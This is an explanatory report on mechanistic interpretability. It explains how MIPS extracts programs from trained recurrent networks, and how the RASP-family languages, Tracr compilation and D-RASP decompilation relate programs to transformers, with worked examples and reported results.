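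### MIPS: training and tidying a small network

A state machine can also be exact and still be a poor description. The running total of ten whole numbers between 0 and 99 has 991 possible values, so a machine would need at least 991 states, with a hundred transitions from most of them. A programmer would write `total = total + x`. MIPS, the method of Michaud and colleagues, looks for numbers or bits in the arrangement of the hidden states and then searches for a formula that updates them.

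MIPS starts by training recurrent networks of many shapes. In each one, a small feed-forward network f updates the hidden state, and another, g, computes the output. The number of hidden units and the width and depth of f and g define about 75 million possible shapes, which MIPS ranks from simple to complex. It moves down the ranking in growing jumps, training five networks with different random seeds for each shape it tries, until one network gets every answer right on a test batch. It then searches backwards for the simplest shape that still works.

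The networks it found were small. One hidden unit was enough for 16 of the 62 benchmark tasks, and the largest network had 81. The sizes often made sense. For example, to output the number from k steps earlier, a network needed k + 1 hidden units, one for the current number and one for each of the k before it.

The next step is to remove some of the arbitrariness in the weights. If the update is linear, it has the form

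h_new = W·h + V·x + b

where W, V and b contain the weights. One can replace h with A·h for any invertible matrix A, adjust the other weights to match, and get a network with the same outputs. Suppose a network has to return the sum of the last two numbers. It could store the current number p and the previous number q, and output p + q. It could also store u = p + q and v = p − q, and output u. The updates for u and v are

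u_new = x + (u + v)/2
v_new = x − (u + v)/2

which is a much less obvious way of remembering two numbers. Michaud and colleagues use five "normalisers" to undo mixtures of this kind.

The first step, whitening, rescales the hidden space so that the states are equally spread in every direction. Its only purpose is to make the next step more numerically stable.

The second puts W into Jordan normal form. Where possible, this makes W diagonal, so that each hidden variable depends only on its own previous value. No choice of A can make W diagonal for a network that remembers the previous number, because q has to take its new value from p. In such cases, Jordan normal form lets one variable pass its value to the next. In the example, it turns u and v back into a chain in which the number moves along one place at each step. Jordan form is very sensitive to small errors, and trained weights are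 never exact, so MIPS treats small deviations from such a chain as zero.

The third normaliser, named after Toeplitz matrices, simplifies how the input enters the chain. For example, if the second variable holds the previous number plus three times the current one, subtracting three times the first variable leaves just the previous number, and the chain still works. The fourth moves constants that affect the output but not later hidden states from f to g. The fifth rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number, so 0.997 becomes 1.

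The effect of the normalisers is clearest in the task of summing the last five numbers. Without them, the extracted program had five variables with updates such as b − c − d − e + x + 480. With them, each variable passed its value to the next, and the output was a + b + c + d + e.

### Finding integers and bits in the hidden states

MIPS must then determine what the hidden states represent. Michaud and colleagues found that networks tend to store integers in a lattice, a regular grid of points that may be stretched, slanted and shifted. Some grid points don't appear in the data because some combinations of integers never occur.

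Suppose a network has one hidden unit, which takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbouring values are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, and their greatest common divisor is 1.5. Each value is therefore 1.5 times an integer plus 0.2:

1.7 = 1.5 × 1 + 0.2
3.2 = 1.5 × 2 + 0.2
6.2 = 1.5 × 4 + 0.2
7.7 = 1.5 × 5 + 0.2

The hidden values stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. The integer 3 never occurred, but its hidden value would be 4.7. When there are several hidden units, MIPS applies the same idea to the areas or volumes of the cells between grid points.

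Noise makes the spacing harder to find. If the middle values were 3.21 and 6.19, the gaps would be 1.51, 2.98 and 1.51. Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find a greatest common divisor, divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders. Here the remainders are 1.47, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01, so it gives a spacing of 0.01, which would fit any numbers with two decimal places. MIPS instead treats small remainders as zero, which here gives 1.47. It tries many thresholds for what counts as small and keeps the lattice with the shortest description, counting both the size of the integers and the remaining errors.

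The lattice doesn't determine which point is zero or which direction is positive, which is probably why the published programs contain strange constants. The program for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each input, and outputs 884 minus the result, which is correct but takes a moment to understand.

When a recurrent network stores b bits, its hidden states form 2ᵇ clusters, sometimes at the corners of a parallelogram and sometimes in no obvious pattern. MIPS tries every way of assigning bit strings to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 possible assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three, and about 21 trillion for four. MIPS recovered a program for the parity of the last three bits but not the last four, possibly in part because there were too many assignments to try.

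### From a lookup table to a program

Once every hidden state is labeled with integers or bits, f and g become lookup tables. MIPS then searches for the shortest formula for each.

In the network that adds binary numbers, about 10,000 hidden vectors fell into four tight clusters. MIPS labelled them with two bits, the output bit and the carry. The next state depends only on the old carry and the two input bits, and only on how many of these three are 1:

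| Number of 1s | New output bit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Two lines of Python express the whole table (the variable names here are clearer than the single letters MIPS uses):

```
new_output = carry ^ s_bit ^ t_bit
new_carry = carry + s_bit + t_bit > 1
```

The symbol ^ means exclusive or, which gives 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. MIPS puts these formulas into a fixed Python template that loops over the input. The resulting program is the ripple-carry adder that Michaud and colleagues later proved correct. To add 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary), the program reads the digits from the right. The first column has two 1s, so it outputs 0 and carries 1. The second has a 1 and the carry, so it also outputs 0 and carries 1. The third has only the carry, so it outputs 1. The result is 100, which is 4 in binary.

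For bits, MIPS can always write a formula that lists every combination giving a 1. If only the number of 1s matters, it also tries a formula based on their sum and returns the shorter of the two. The results can be clumsy. Its program for the bitwise "and" of two lists has two state variables and a formula with six clauses, although "c and d" would be enough. The program gives the right answer for every input but is hard to understand.

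For integers, MIPS first tries a linear formula with whole-number coefficients. If that fails, it tries every formula of up to six symbols in a small language with addition, subtraction, multiplication, remainders, absolute values and a few other operations. The language has no maximum operation, and the formula that computes the maximum using |a − b|, given at the beginning of this report, is too long and also needs a division by two. This may explain why MIPS failed to recover the running maximum, even though a network with a single hidden unit had learned it.

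Unlike an extracted machine, a formula can cover states that the network never visited. The rule total = total + x, for example, gives an answer even for lists much longer than those in training. But the extraction doesn't show that the network itself would follow the rule on such lists, and the example of the Neural GPU suggests that it might not.

### How often it works, and why it fails

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, each of which turns one or two lists of 10 or 20 integers into another list. MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of them, while GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and 19 went unsolved. MIPS did best where the update was linear, as in sums over the last few numbers or simple simulations of moving objects. It recovered addition in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7.

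The benchmark excludes every task that the networks failed to learn perfectly, so MIPS's score measures how often it can extract a program once a network has solved the task. Its success rate on new tasks would be lower. The comparison with GPT-4, made in January 2024, was uneven because GPT-4 saw one pair of lists per task and had three attempts, while the networks trained for at least 10,000 steps on 4,096 examples at a time. Michaud and colleagues only wanted to know whether MIPS could solve some tasks that a language model couldn't, and they found that it could.

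Michaud and colleagues identify two main reasons why MIPS fails. One is noise in the lookup tables. For the task |current| − |previous|, the hidden states were close to a lattice, but MIPS assigned the wrong integer to a few of them. A person looking at the table could guess the formula and treat the exceptions as errors, but MIPS accepts only formulas that fit all the data points it checks, so a few wrong entries can rule out the correct one. They suggest training on a smaller range of numbers, which would probably reduce the noise.

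The other reason is that some networks compute with continuous variables. In the majority tasks, a network has to output the most common number so far. With only 0s and 1s, a programmer would keep a counter, adding 1 for each 1 and subtracting 1 for each 0, and MIPS could in principle recover it as a lattice. Suppose, though, that a network learned a slightly leaky counter:

h_new = 0.96·h + 1 after a 1
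h_new = 0.96·h − 1 after a 0

For lists of up to ten symbols, the sign of h still gives the right majority whenever there is one, but h now depends on the order of the symbols. After five 1s and four 0s, where a true counter would be at 1, h can be anywhere from about 0.15 to 1.54. After six 1s and four 0s, where a true counter would be at 2, it can be as low as 0.85. The two ranges overlap, so there are no separate clusters to label. The trained networks may have used some other continuous quantity, but MIPS failed on all three majority tasks, and Michaud and colleagues attribute the failures to continuous computation. They suggest adding floating-point variables to the method. A later collection called AlgZoo illustrates that even very small networks can be hard to explain for reasons like this.

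### Language-model agents on the same tasks

In *Agentic Reverse Engineering*, Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) test how well language models can write programs from examples alone. Their benchmark, IO2CodeBench, has 125 tasks, and its easiest level contains 62 tasks based on those in the MIPS benchmark. For each task, the model sees eight examples and has to write a program that passes 15 hidden tests. The model has no trained network to inspect, so a correct program describes the task but not how any particular network solves it.

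When Dong and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 directly for a program, it solved 35% of these 62 tasks. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly edits programs and keeps the better ones, solved 52% with the same model. Their agent, DIO-Agent, solved 61% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 66% with Qwen-3.6-Plus. DIO-Agent works through the examples from easy to hard and receives a list of the cases its program got wrong. It is also told to try simple changes, such as replacing a constant with a variable, before adding conditions or loops. Removing those instructions did not change the score on the easiest tasks but lowered the average over all the levels from 59% to 54%.

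MIPS's 32 out of 62 is also 52%, but the two benchmarks measure different things. The agents had only eight examples per task and whatever their models had learned from human code. MIPS used no human code, but it had a very large number of examples and was tested only on tasks that a network had already learned. The agents' scores show that GPT-4's 2024 result is no longer a good guide to how well language models do on such tasks, and newer models would probably score higher.

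With DeepSeek-V3.2, DIO-Agent failed on binary addition, which MIPS had solved, and on all three majority tasks, which MIPS had also failed to solve. Most of its failures came from programs that overfitted the examples. Dong and colleagues examined 115 runs from every level of the benchmark except the one with image inputs. In 42 of them, the final program failed the hidden tests, and 36 of those programs had passed every visible example. These 36 programs averaged 834 characters, compared with 250 for the successful ones.

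In a further experiment, Dong and colleagues let the agent choose its own inputs and see the correct outputs, much as L* does with membership queries. They tried this on a quarter of the tasks from each level. DIO-Agent solved 52% of the easiest tasks and AlphaEvolve solved 39%. Both figures are lower than on the full set, but the selection of tasks was different, so they don't show whether choosing the inputs helped.

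## Which programming languages match what a transformer computes?

The programs that MIPS extracts loop over the input one item at a time. A transformer has no such loop, so such a program would misdescribe its steps even if it got every output right. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small language based on the transformer's operations.

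### RASP

A RASP program works with sequences that have one value for each position of the input, and with tables that have one row and one column for each position. It starts from two sequences: `tokens`, which is the input itself, and `indices`, which numbers the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. The main operations each match a part of the transformer:

| RASP | What it does | Part of the transformer |
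|---|---|---|
| sequence | holds one value per position | part of the residual stream |
| element-wise operation | does the same calculation at each position separately | feed-forward layer |
| `select` | makes a true-or-false table of which positions read from which | attention weights |
| `aggregate` | averages the selected values for each reading position | output of an attention head |
| `selector_width` | counts the selected positions in each row | one or two heads, then a feed-forward layer |

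`select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison such as "equals" or "less than", and returns a table. Each row represents a position that reads, and each column represents a position it could read from. If a row selects the first two entries of [10, 20, 30], `aggregate` returns their average, 15, for that row's position.

RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a standard transformer runs a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues meant RASP for tasks that people already know how to program, and they do not expect anyone to write a language model in it.

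### A histogram and a sort, worked by hand

Take the input 4, 2, 7, 2, 5. A histogram program replaces each number with how often it occurs:

```
same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
histogram = selector_width(same)
```

The table `same` has a 1 wherever two positions hold the same number:

| Reading position | 4 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 5 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (holds 4) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
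| 1 (holds 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 (holds 7) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 (holds 2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 (holds 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The output is the list of counts 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. An attention head can't produce these counts directly, because it can only average. RASP therefore uses a marker at the start of the sequence, and every position reads from the marker as well as from the positions it has selected. The marker has the value 1 and every other position has the value 0, so a position that selects w positions besides the marker receives x = 1/(w + 1). A feed-forward layer then computes 1/x − 1, which equals w. For each 2 in the output, the head returns 1/3 and the feed-forward layer returns 2.

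Sorting takes two rounds of attention. Each position counts how many numbers are smaller than its own, which gives its rank, and each number then moves to the position with that rank:

```
smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <)
rank = selector_width(smaller)
place = select(rank, indices, ==)
result = aggregate(place, tokens)
```

For 4, 2, 7, 2, 5 the ranks are 2, 0, 4, 0, 3. Both 2s have rank 0 and nothing has rank 1. Position 1 therefore selects nothing and gets the default value 0, and the program returns 2, 0, 4, 5, 7. To fix this, Weiss and colleagues also count equal numbers that come earlier in the input:

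```
smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <) or
          (select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <))
```

The ranks are now 2, 0, 4, 1, 3. Position 0 takes the first 2, position 1 takes the second, and the output is 2, 2, 4, 5, 7.

This program must compute the ranks before it can move the numbers, so it needs two layers with one head each. Weiss and colleagues used their programs to predict how large a transformer each of eight tasks would need, and trained four transformers of that size per task. The best of the four got more than 99.5% of outputs right on seven tasks and 96% on the eighth. Removing a layer often lowered accuracy sharply, for example from an average of 99.9% to 23.1% on reversing a sequence.

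Sorting accuracy hardly fell, reaching 99.0% with one layer and 99.9% with one layer and two heads. From the fairly uniform attention patterns, Weiss and colleagues inferred that these networks had learned a different method, bucket sort, which works because there were only 100 possible symbols. A head that attends equally to every position can give each position the frequency of every symbol. In the example, there are two 2s and one each of 4, 5 and 7. The 2s and the 4 fill positions 0 to 2, so the output at position 3 must be 5, which can be computed without attending to other positions again. Weiss and colleagues could get a transformer to use attention patterns like those of the ranking program, but only by adding those patterns to its training target.

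### Tracr: compiling a program into weights

The original RASP tool works out how many layers and heads a program needs but doesn't produce weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote a compiler, *Tracr*, that does. It traces how the program's variables depend on one another and lists every value each could take. It then turns element-wise operations into feed-forward blocks and select-aggregate pairs into attention heads, arranges these in layers, and writes out the weight matrices.

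Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of all other variables, so there is no superposition and a researcher can read off each variable directly. A numerical variable has one direction, and its value is the distance along it. A categorical variable has one direction for each possible value. If ranks run from 0 to 4, for instance, a rank of 3 becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0).

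One of Lindner and colleagues' example transformers computes the fraction of symbols up to each position that are x. Its residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the input. For the input xacx, a feed-forward layer writes 1, 0, 0, 1 into the thirteenth dimension to mark the x's. An attention head then averages these marks over the current and earlier positions and writes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 into the fourteenth.

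RASP's selectors are all-or-nothing, whereas softmax gives every position some weight. Tracr approximates the selectors by using extreme scores. By default, a selected position scores about 100 more than an unselected one, so its weight is e¹⁰⁰ times as large. If no position in a row is selected, the start marker, with a score of 50, takes practically all the weight. Tracr does not allow "and" or "or" between selectors, so it can't compile the tie-breaking sort as written. Lindner and colleagues instead add a small multiple of the position number to each value. With a multiple of 0.1, the example becomes 4.0, 2.1, 7.2, 2.3, 5.4, which has no ties.

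### Test cases with a known answer

An interpretability tool's explanation of a compiled network can be compared with the source program, whereas for an ordinary network there is usually no correct explanation to compare it with. Conmy and colleagues used networks compiled with Tracr this way to evaluate an automatic circuit finder. *TracrBench* (2024) uses language models to write the RASP programs, so researchers don't have to write every test case by hand.

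*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) introduces a method that compares the hidden activations of two networks to judge whether they run the same algorithm, without working out what the algorithm is. To check the method, Sun and Toneva hard-coded six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They generated 100 variants of each program, with different weights and architectures. Networks with the same program got high similarity scores. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. Sun and Toneva could interpret these scores only because they knew which program each network ran.

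Compiled networks are unusually easy to interpret. Their variables align with individual dimensions of the residual stream, and they lack layer normalisation, which rescales that stream in standard transformers. They also return a single answer, whereas a language model returns probabilities. A tool could do well on compiled networks by exploiting these features and then fail on trained ones. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard passing tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

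"Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability" also tried to make its compiled networks more realistic by squeezing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compiled weights were frozen, and only a matrix that translates between the large and small residual streams was trained. The training objective rewarded correct outputs and agreement with the original network after every layer. The program for computing fractions of x still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. The compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean the same direction. It seemed to store each rank as a single number, whereas the compiled network had a separate dimension for each possible rank. The source code therefore no longer described exactly how the network worked, even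 though training had changed only one matrix.

### ALTA: loops and sparse rules

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a language and compiler that add loops. The compiler turns a program into a transformer in which every layer has the same weights, so each layer runs one pass of the loop. ALTA also replaces Tracr's lookup tables, which list every combination of values, with rules that include only the relevant variables. One ALTA program solves SCAN, a benchmark that turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables can take more than 10⁶⁰ combinations of values, but the compiled feed-forward layers need fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

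Another ALTA program computes parity, which is whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. In each layer, one more position combines its own bit with the finished result to its left. For the string 1, 0, 1, the results are 1, 1 and 0, and the final 0 means "even". The version that refers to neighbours by relative position works for strings of any length, given enough layers.

Shaw and colleagues then trained several kinds of transformer on parity in the usual way, with strings of up to 20 symbols. The networks could handle some longer strings, but not strings with more 1s than they had seen in training. A program that counts the 1s and looks up the count in a table would fail in the same way, because training on short strings never fills in the entries for higher counts. On SCAN, transformers with up to 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers also generalised poorly, although the compiled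 network made no mistakes.

### What the dialects forbid

Yang and Chiang (2024) object in *Counting Like Transformers* that RASP assumes too much. RASP lets an attention head average over a chosen set of positions and ignore all others completely, which softmax can only approximate. Its selectors can use any comparison, while a real head must compute its scores as products of queries and keys. RASP also assumes a feed-forward layer can compute any function. Tracr compiles a subset of RASP into real transformer weights, but these only approximate the original program and only work up to a maximum input length.

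Their own dialect, C-RASP, is more restrictive, and they proved that every C-RASP program compiles exactly into a transformer with ordinary softmax attention, for inputs of any length. Its only way to move information between positions is to count how many positions so far have some property. Programs can add, subtract and compare these counts. To check whether round brackets balance, for example, a program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position and marks a violation wherever there are more closing ones:

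| Input | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At the end the two counts are equal, but there has been a violation, so the program rejects the string.

Counting suits attention because a head that gives equal weight to all earlier positions returns a symbol's count divided by the number of positions, including the start marker. After four symbols, a count of 2 becomes 2/5. The counts of opening and closing brackets have the same divisor, so the network can compare them without undoing the division.

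C-RASP can't compare a number at one position with a number at another. The sort above does this when it matches position 3 with the token that has rank 3. Yang and Chiang suspect that C-RASP also can't tell whether a string contains two a's in a row, or whether two kinds of bracket nest correctly. RASP can check nesting for any number of bracket types.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) introduced RASP-L, a language meant for programs that transformers learn easily, so it leaves out some that they can represent. RASP-L restricts certain operations on position numbers. Zhou and colleagues also excluded some programs, such as computing parity by adding up the 1s and taking the remainder, on intuitive grounds. Shaw and colleagues later gave a more principled reason. Such programs contain rules that matter only for inputs longer than those in the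 training set, so the training data can't determine those rules.

| Language | Characteristic feature | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| RASP | any comparison between two positions | no loops that depend on the input |
| Tracr's version of RASP | compiles to weights | no combined selectors, fixed maximum length |
| ALTA | loops through repeated layers | little numerical calculation, no probabilities |
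| RASP-L | meant to contain what transformers learn easily | no loops, limited use of position numbers |
| C-RASP | exact compilation for any length | only counting across positions |

### Short programs and longer inputs

Zhou and colleagues used RASP-L to predict when a transformer will work on inputs longer than those in training. They conjecture that this is likely if one fixed transformer can solve the task at every length, the solution can be written as a simple RASP-L program, and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that would fail on other inputs. For example, if a network is trained to find the largest number using only lists in ascending order, "copy the last number" also fits the data and is probably shorter than the correct program.

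The idea behind the conjecture is that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. In one experiment, the network received two numbers and had to count from one to the other. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, it was almost perfectly accurate on sequences of 100. Across the tasks in the paper, transformers generalised well to inputs 10 symbols longer than in training only when the task had a short RASP-L program. Zhou and colleagues also changed the format of addition and parity problems, including the intermediate steps that the network writes down, so that a RASP-L program could solve them. Transformers trained from scratch then generalised on both tasks. This is better evidence than the correlation across tasks, because the researchers used the conjecture to decide what to change.

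The conjecture is still hard to test fairly. Zhou and colleagues counted a task as hard if they couldn't write a short program for it, but such a program may still exist. They also define RASP-L as a learnable subset of RASP, so some of the agreement between learnable tasks and RASP-L programs may come from how they chose the language.

C-RASP avoids part of this problem because its definition is mathematical. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) develops the theory for transformers with absolute position encodings, which give each position its own vector. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, list it among several papers that connect C-RASP with length generalisation, and credit it with showing that C-RASP is strictly weaker than FO(M), a logic that can express every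 transformer whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. Yang and Chiang suspect that multiplying whole numbers is a task FO(M) can express but C-RASP cannot, and transformers do have trouble with multiplication in practice.

The results for parity complicate the idea that transformers tend to learn simple programs. After Shaw and colleagues removed every rule that the training data didn't need, the position-by-position program had 7 ALTA rules and the program that adds up the 1s had 31. The trained networks nevertheless behaved like the 31-rule program, which is more complicated by rule count but needs only one layer.

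### Being able to run a program

These results don't show which program a trained transformer runs. Yang and Chiang proved that for any transformer with fixed numerical precision and no position encodings, some C-RASP program accepts exactly the same strings. But the theorem doesn't limit the program's length, and the program only has to match the transformer's outputs. Zhou and colleagues call their conjecture "phenomenological" because it predicts behaviour, and they don't claim that the learned weights resemble a compiled program. They found some evidence that their counting networks ran the intended algorithm, and left a fuller investigation to future work.

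A transformer can run both the ranking program and bucket sort, so a network that sorts correctly may have learned either. Huang and colleagues also note this gap between what transformers can compute and what trained ones do, and they try to close it by translating the trained weights into another dialect, D-RASP.

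## Can an ordinarily trained transformer be turned into a readable program?

Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformer weights, so it can also supply data for training a network to do the reverse. Researchers can generate hundreds of thousands of random programs, compile them, and train the network to recover each program from the compiled weights. They tried this on compiled transformers before anyone decompiled a transformer that had learned its weights from data.

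### Running Tracr backwards

In *Inverse Tracr*, Baker (2023) points out that somebody could write an exact inverse of Tracr by hand. That inverse would work only on Tracr's output, and Baker wanted a method that might carry over to trained transformers, so Baker trained a "meta-model", a network that takes another network's weights as its input. The meta-model correctly predicted up to 73% of the symbols in the source programs. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, by Langosco and colleagues, describes using meta-models both to write RASP code for compiled transformers and to detect trojans in image networks.

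Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a decompiler on about 533,000 pairs, each made up of a program of 5 to 12 lines and the transformer compiled from it. The decompiler reads the transformer's weight matrices one at a time and writes the program piece by piece. On 1,000 new programs, 26% of its outputs were identical to the source and 73% computed the same function. In one mismatch, one program took the absolute value of x and the other turned negative numbers into zero, but both gave the same answers because x was a count and never negative.

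Both papers report 73%, but Baker counted symbols, while Thurnherr and Riesen counted whole working programs, which is a much harder test. Using random programs may have made that test a little easier, because different random programs often behave the same way. In a sample of 10,000, about 60% gave the same outputs as some other program in the dataset on 1,000 test inputs.

Neither result carried over to ordinary transformers. Compiled weights are mostly zeros and neatly arranged, whereas trained weights are dense and unstructured, and nobody has a large collection of trained transformers paired with the correct programs. The decompiler was also about a thousand times larger than the transformers it decompiled, and even its correct outputs could take a person several minutes to understand.

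Baker tried to move from compiled transformers toward ordinarily trained ones in steps. One set of transformers had a compressed residual stream, as in the experiment by Lindner and colleagues. For another set, Baker trained all the weights from scratch so that each block reproduced the output of the corresponding block in a compiled transformer. The correct program for these transformers is known in advance, but ordinary training doesn't supervise a network block by block. A year later, Thurnherr and Riesen still listed compressed transformers as future work.

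### D-RASP

Huang and colleagues rewrite the weights of a single trained transformer as code, so their method needs no example programs. In their conference slides, they describe it as, to their knowledge, the first method that converts naturally trained transformers to RASP.

Their dialect, D-RASP ("Decompiled RASP"), starts from two variables. At each position, `token` holds a list with one entry for every symbol in the vocabulary, with 1 for the symbol at that position and 0 for all others. If the vocabulary is a, b and c, then b becomes (0, 1, 0). The variable `pos` encodes the position number in the same way. Programs build further variables with four operations:

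| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| `select` | uses a matrix to give a score to each pair of positions |
| `aggregate` | turns the scores into weights with softmax and averages a variable over the current and earlier positions |
| `element_wise_op` | applies a function at each position separately |
| `project` | uses a matrix to give a score to each possible output symbol |

The program adds up the scores from all its `project` lines, and the symbol with the highest total is the prediction.

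The matrices are easy to read when they act on `token`. When a position that holds b reads from a position that holds c, the score is the entry in row b and column c. These scores can be any real numbers, whereas the original RASP uses true-or-false selectors. If three positions get scores of 2, 0 and 0, softmax gives them weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. D-RASP can therefore reproduce a transformer's attention exactly. Huang and colleagues also prove that a restricted version, with rounded values and without `pos`, computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP.

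### One variable for each path

The translation relies on the fact that a transformer adds its intermediate results together. Before the first layer, the residual stream at each position is

E · token + P · pos

where E contains a vector for each symbol and P a vector for each position. An attention head computes its scores by multiplying a query version of this sum with a key version. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, one for each combination of token and position. The term for two tokens is

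token(i)ᵀ · (Eᵀ Qᵀ K E) · token(s)

where i is the reading position, s is the position it reads from, and Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. The product in brackets is a table with one row and one column per symbol. For a vocabulary of three symbols it has nine entries, whether the residual stream has 16 dimensions or 256.

The head's output is likewise a mixture of symbols plus a mixture of positions, which the translation keeps as two separate variables. Later heads read these variables and produce new ones, so each variable corresponds to one path through the network, such as from `token` through the second head of layer 1 and then the fourth head of layer 3.

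Layer normalisation makes a transformer harder to turn into a program. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so (4, 2) and (8, 4) both become (1, −1). Because the divisor depends on the whole vector, we can't split the vector into parts and follow each one separately. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that using a constant divisor would hardly change the network's outputs, which they call the linear layer norm assumption. With a constant divisor of 1, (8, 4) would become (2, −2), so the assumption holds only if the rest of the network doesn't depend on such differences. They support it by citing Baroni and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models to satisfy it with little loss of performance. If the assumption holds exactly, the D-RASP program provably computes the same function as the transformer.

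The number of paths multiplies with every layer. In a network with four heads per layer, each variable can go through any of the four heads or bypass them all, so one variable becomes five. Each of these can then go through the feed-forward layer or bypass it, which doubles the number to ten. Two starting variables therefore become 20 after one layer, then 200, 2,000 and 20,000 after the next three. Each head in the fourth layer needs a selector for every pair of the 2,000 variables that reach it. That is 4 million selectors per head and 16 million for the layer, and the whole program has 16,201,616 lines.

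This count assumes that every feed-forward layer splits into single-variable functions, which is only approximately true. Without splitting, Huang and colleagues' formula for program length gives 331,700 lines for the same network, still far too many to read.

### Pruning the program

To find the lines that matter, Huang and colleagues adapt a method that Li and Janson developed for finding circuits. They attach a gate to every connection. An open gate passes on the sending component's output, and a closed gate passes on a constant. Training adjusts the gates and the constants together to minimise

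D + λ · (expected number of open gates)

where D measures how far the pruned network's output probabilities are from the original's. Training also chooses the constant divisors for layer normalisation. Learning the replacement constants makes the test of each connection fairer, because an arbitrary value such as zero could disrupt later layers even if they never used the information that the connection carried.

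To avoid writing out all 16 million lines, Huang and colleagues prune in stages. They first prune connections between whole components, such as one head feeding another, and each removal eliminates every path that uses the connection. They then expand the remaining connections into paths and prune again. Finally, they expand the attention scores into pairs of variables and prune those. Larger values of λ give shorter programs that match the network less often. Decompilation counts as successful if some program matches the network on at least 90% of inputs, and they keep the shortest such program. A program matches the network on an input if both make the same prediction at every position that counts towards the training loss.

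The remaining lines still contain learned matrices and functions, and the last step is to try replacing these with named ones from a library. For matrices, the library includes "same symbol" (`k==q`), "previous position" (`k==q-1`), "every third position" and "equal scores for everything". For functions, it includes leaving the input unchanged and "hardening" it, which puts 1 at the largest entry and 0 everywhere else. A replacement stays if the program still matches the network about as closely as before. When no named matrix works, further training pushes the learned matrix's entries towards zero and whole numbers. When no named function works, the learned function stays, and people have to work out what it does from sample inputs and the output symbols those inputs make more likely.

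### Finding the most frequent character

For the simplest task, the network reads a string of letters and outputs the most common one. The extracted program is:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first line has no selectors, so every position gets the same weight and `a1` holds the frequency of each symbol. For the string "obro" between a start marker and a separator, the frequency is 2/6 for o and 1/6 each for b and r. The second line ignores the markers and uses these frequencies directly as scores for the output, so o has the highest score.

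Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer and a four-layer network on this task. The initial translation had 56 lines for the one-layer network and 16,201,616 for the four-layer network, and both shrank to these three lines. MIPS had failed on all its majority tasks, but the same problem is about as easy as possible for a transformer, because an attention head already computes averages.

### Copying a list

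In another task, the network receives a list without repeated numbers, such as 14, 23, 6, 9, and has to write it out again. Without the special rules for markers, the extracted program is:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
```

The first two lines store the previous symbol at every position. Suppose the network has already written 14 and 23:

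| Symbol | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a1` | – | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |

The current symbol is the 23 on the right. The third line selects the position where `a1` is 23. That position holds 6, so the network writes 6 next. Interpretability researchers had already found this mechanism in language models and call it an induction head. Zhou and colleagues had proposed it as the way transformers copy lists without repeats. If 23 occurred twice in the list, the third line would select two positions and the program would mix their symbols.

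A conventional circuit describes this computation poorly. For the list above, it would connect the next output to the position of the 6. In another list the relevant number could be anywhere, so a circuit that covers many lists must connect the output to every position, and it still applies to lists of only one length. The program replaces these connections with a single `aggregate` line that works for any length. This is possible because each gate in the pruning step acts on all positions at once.

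Programs also leave out which head or layer performs an operation. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks to find the most frequent character, each with a different random seed. Pruning left seven different graphs of connections, but all ten networks yielded the same program.

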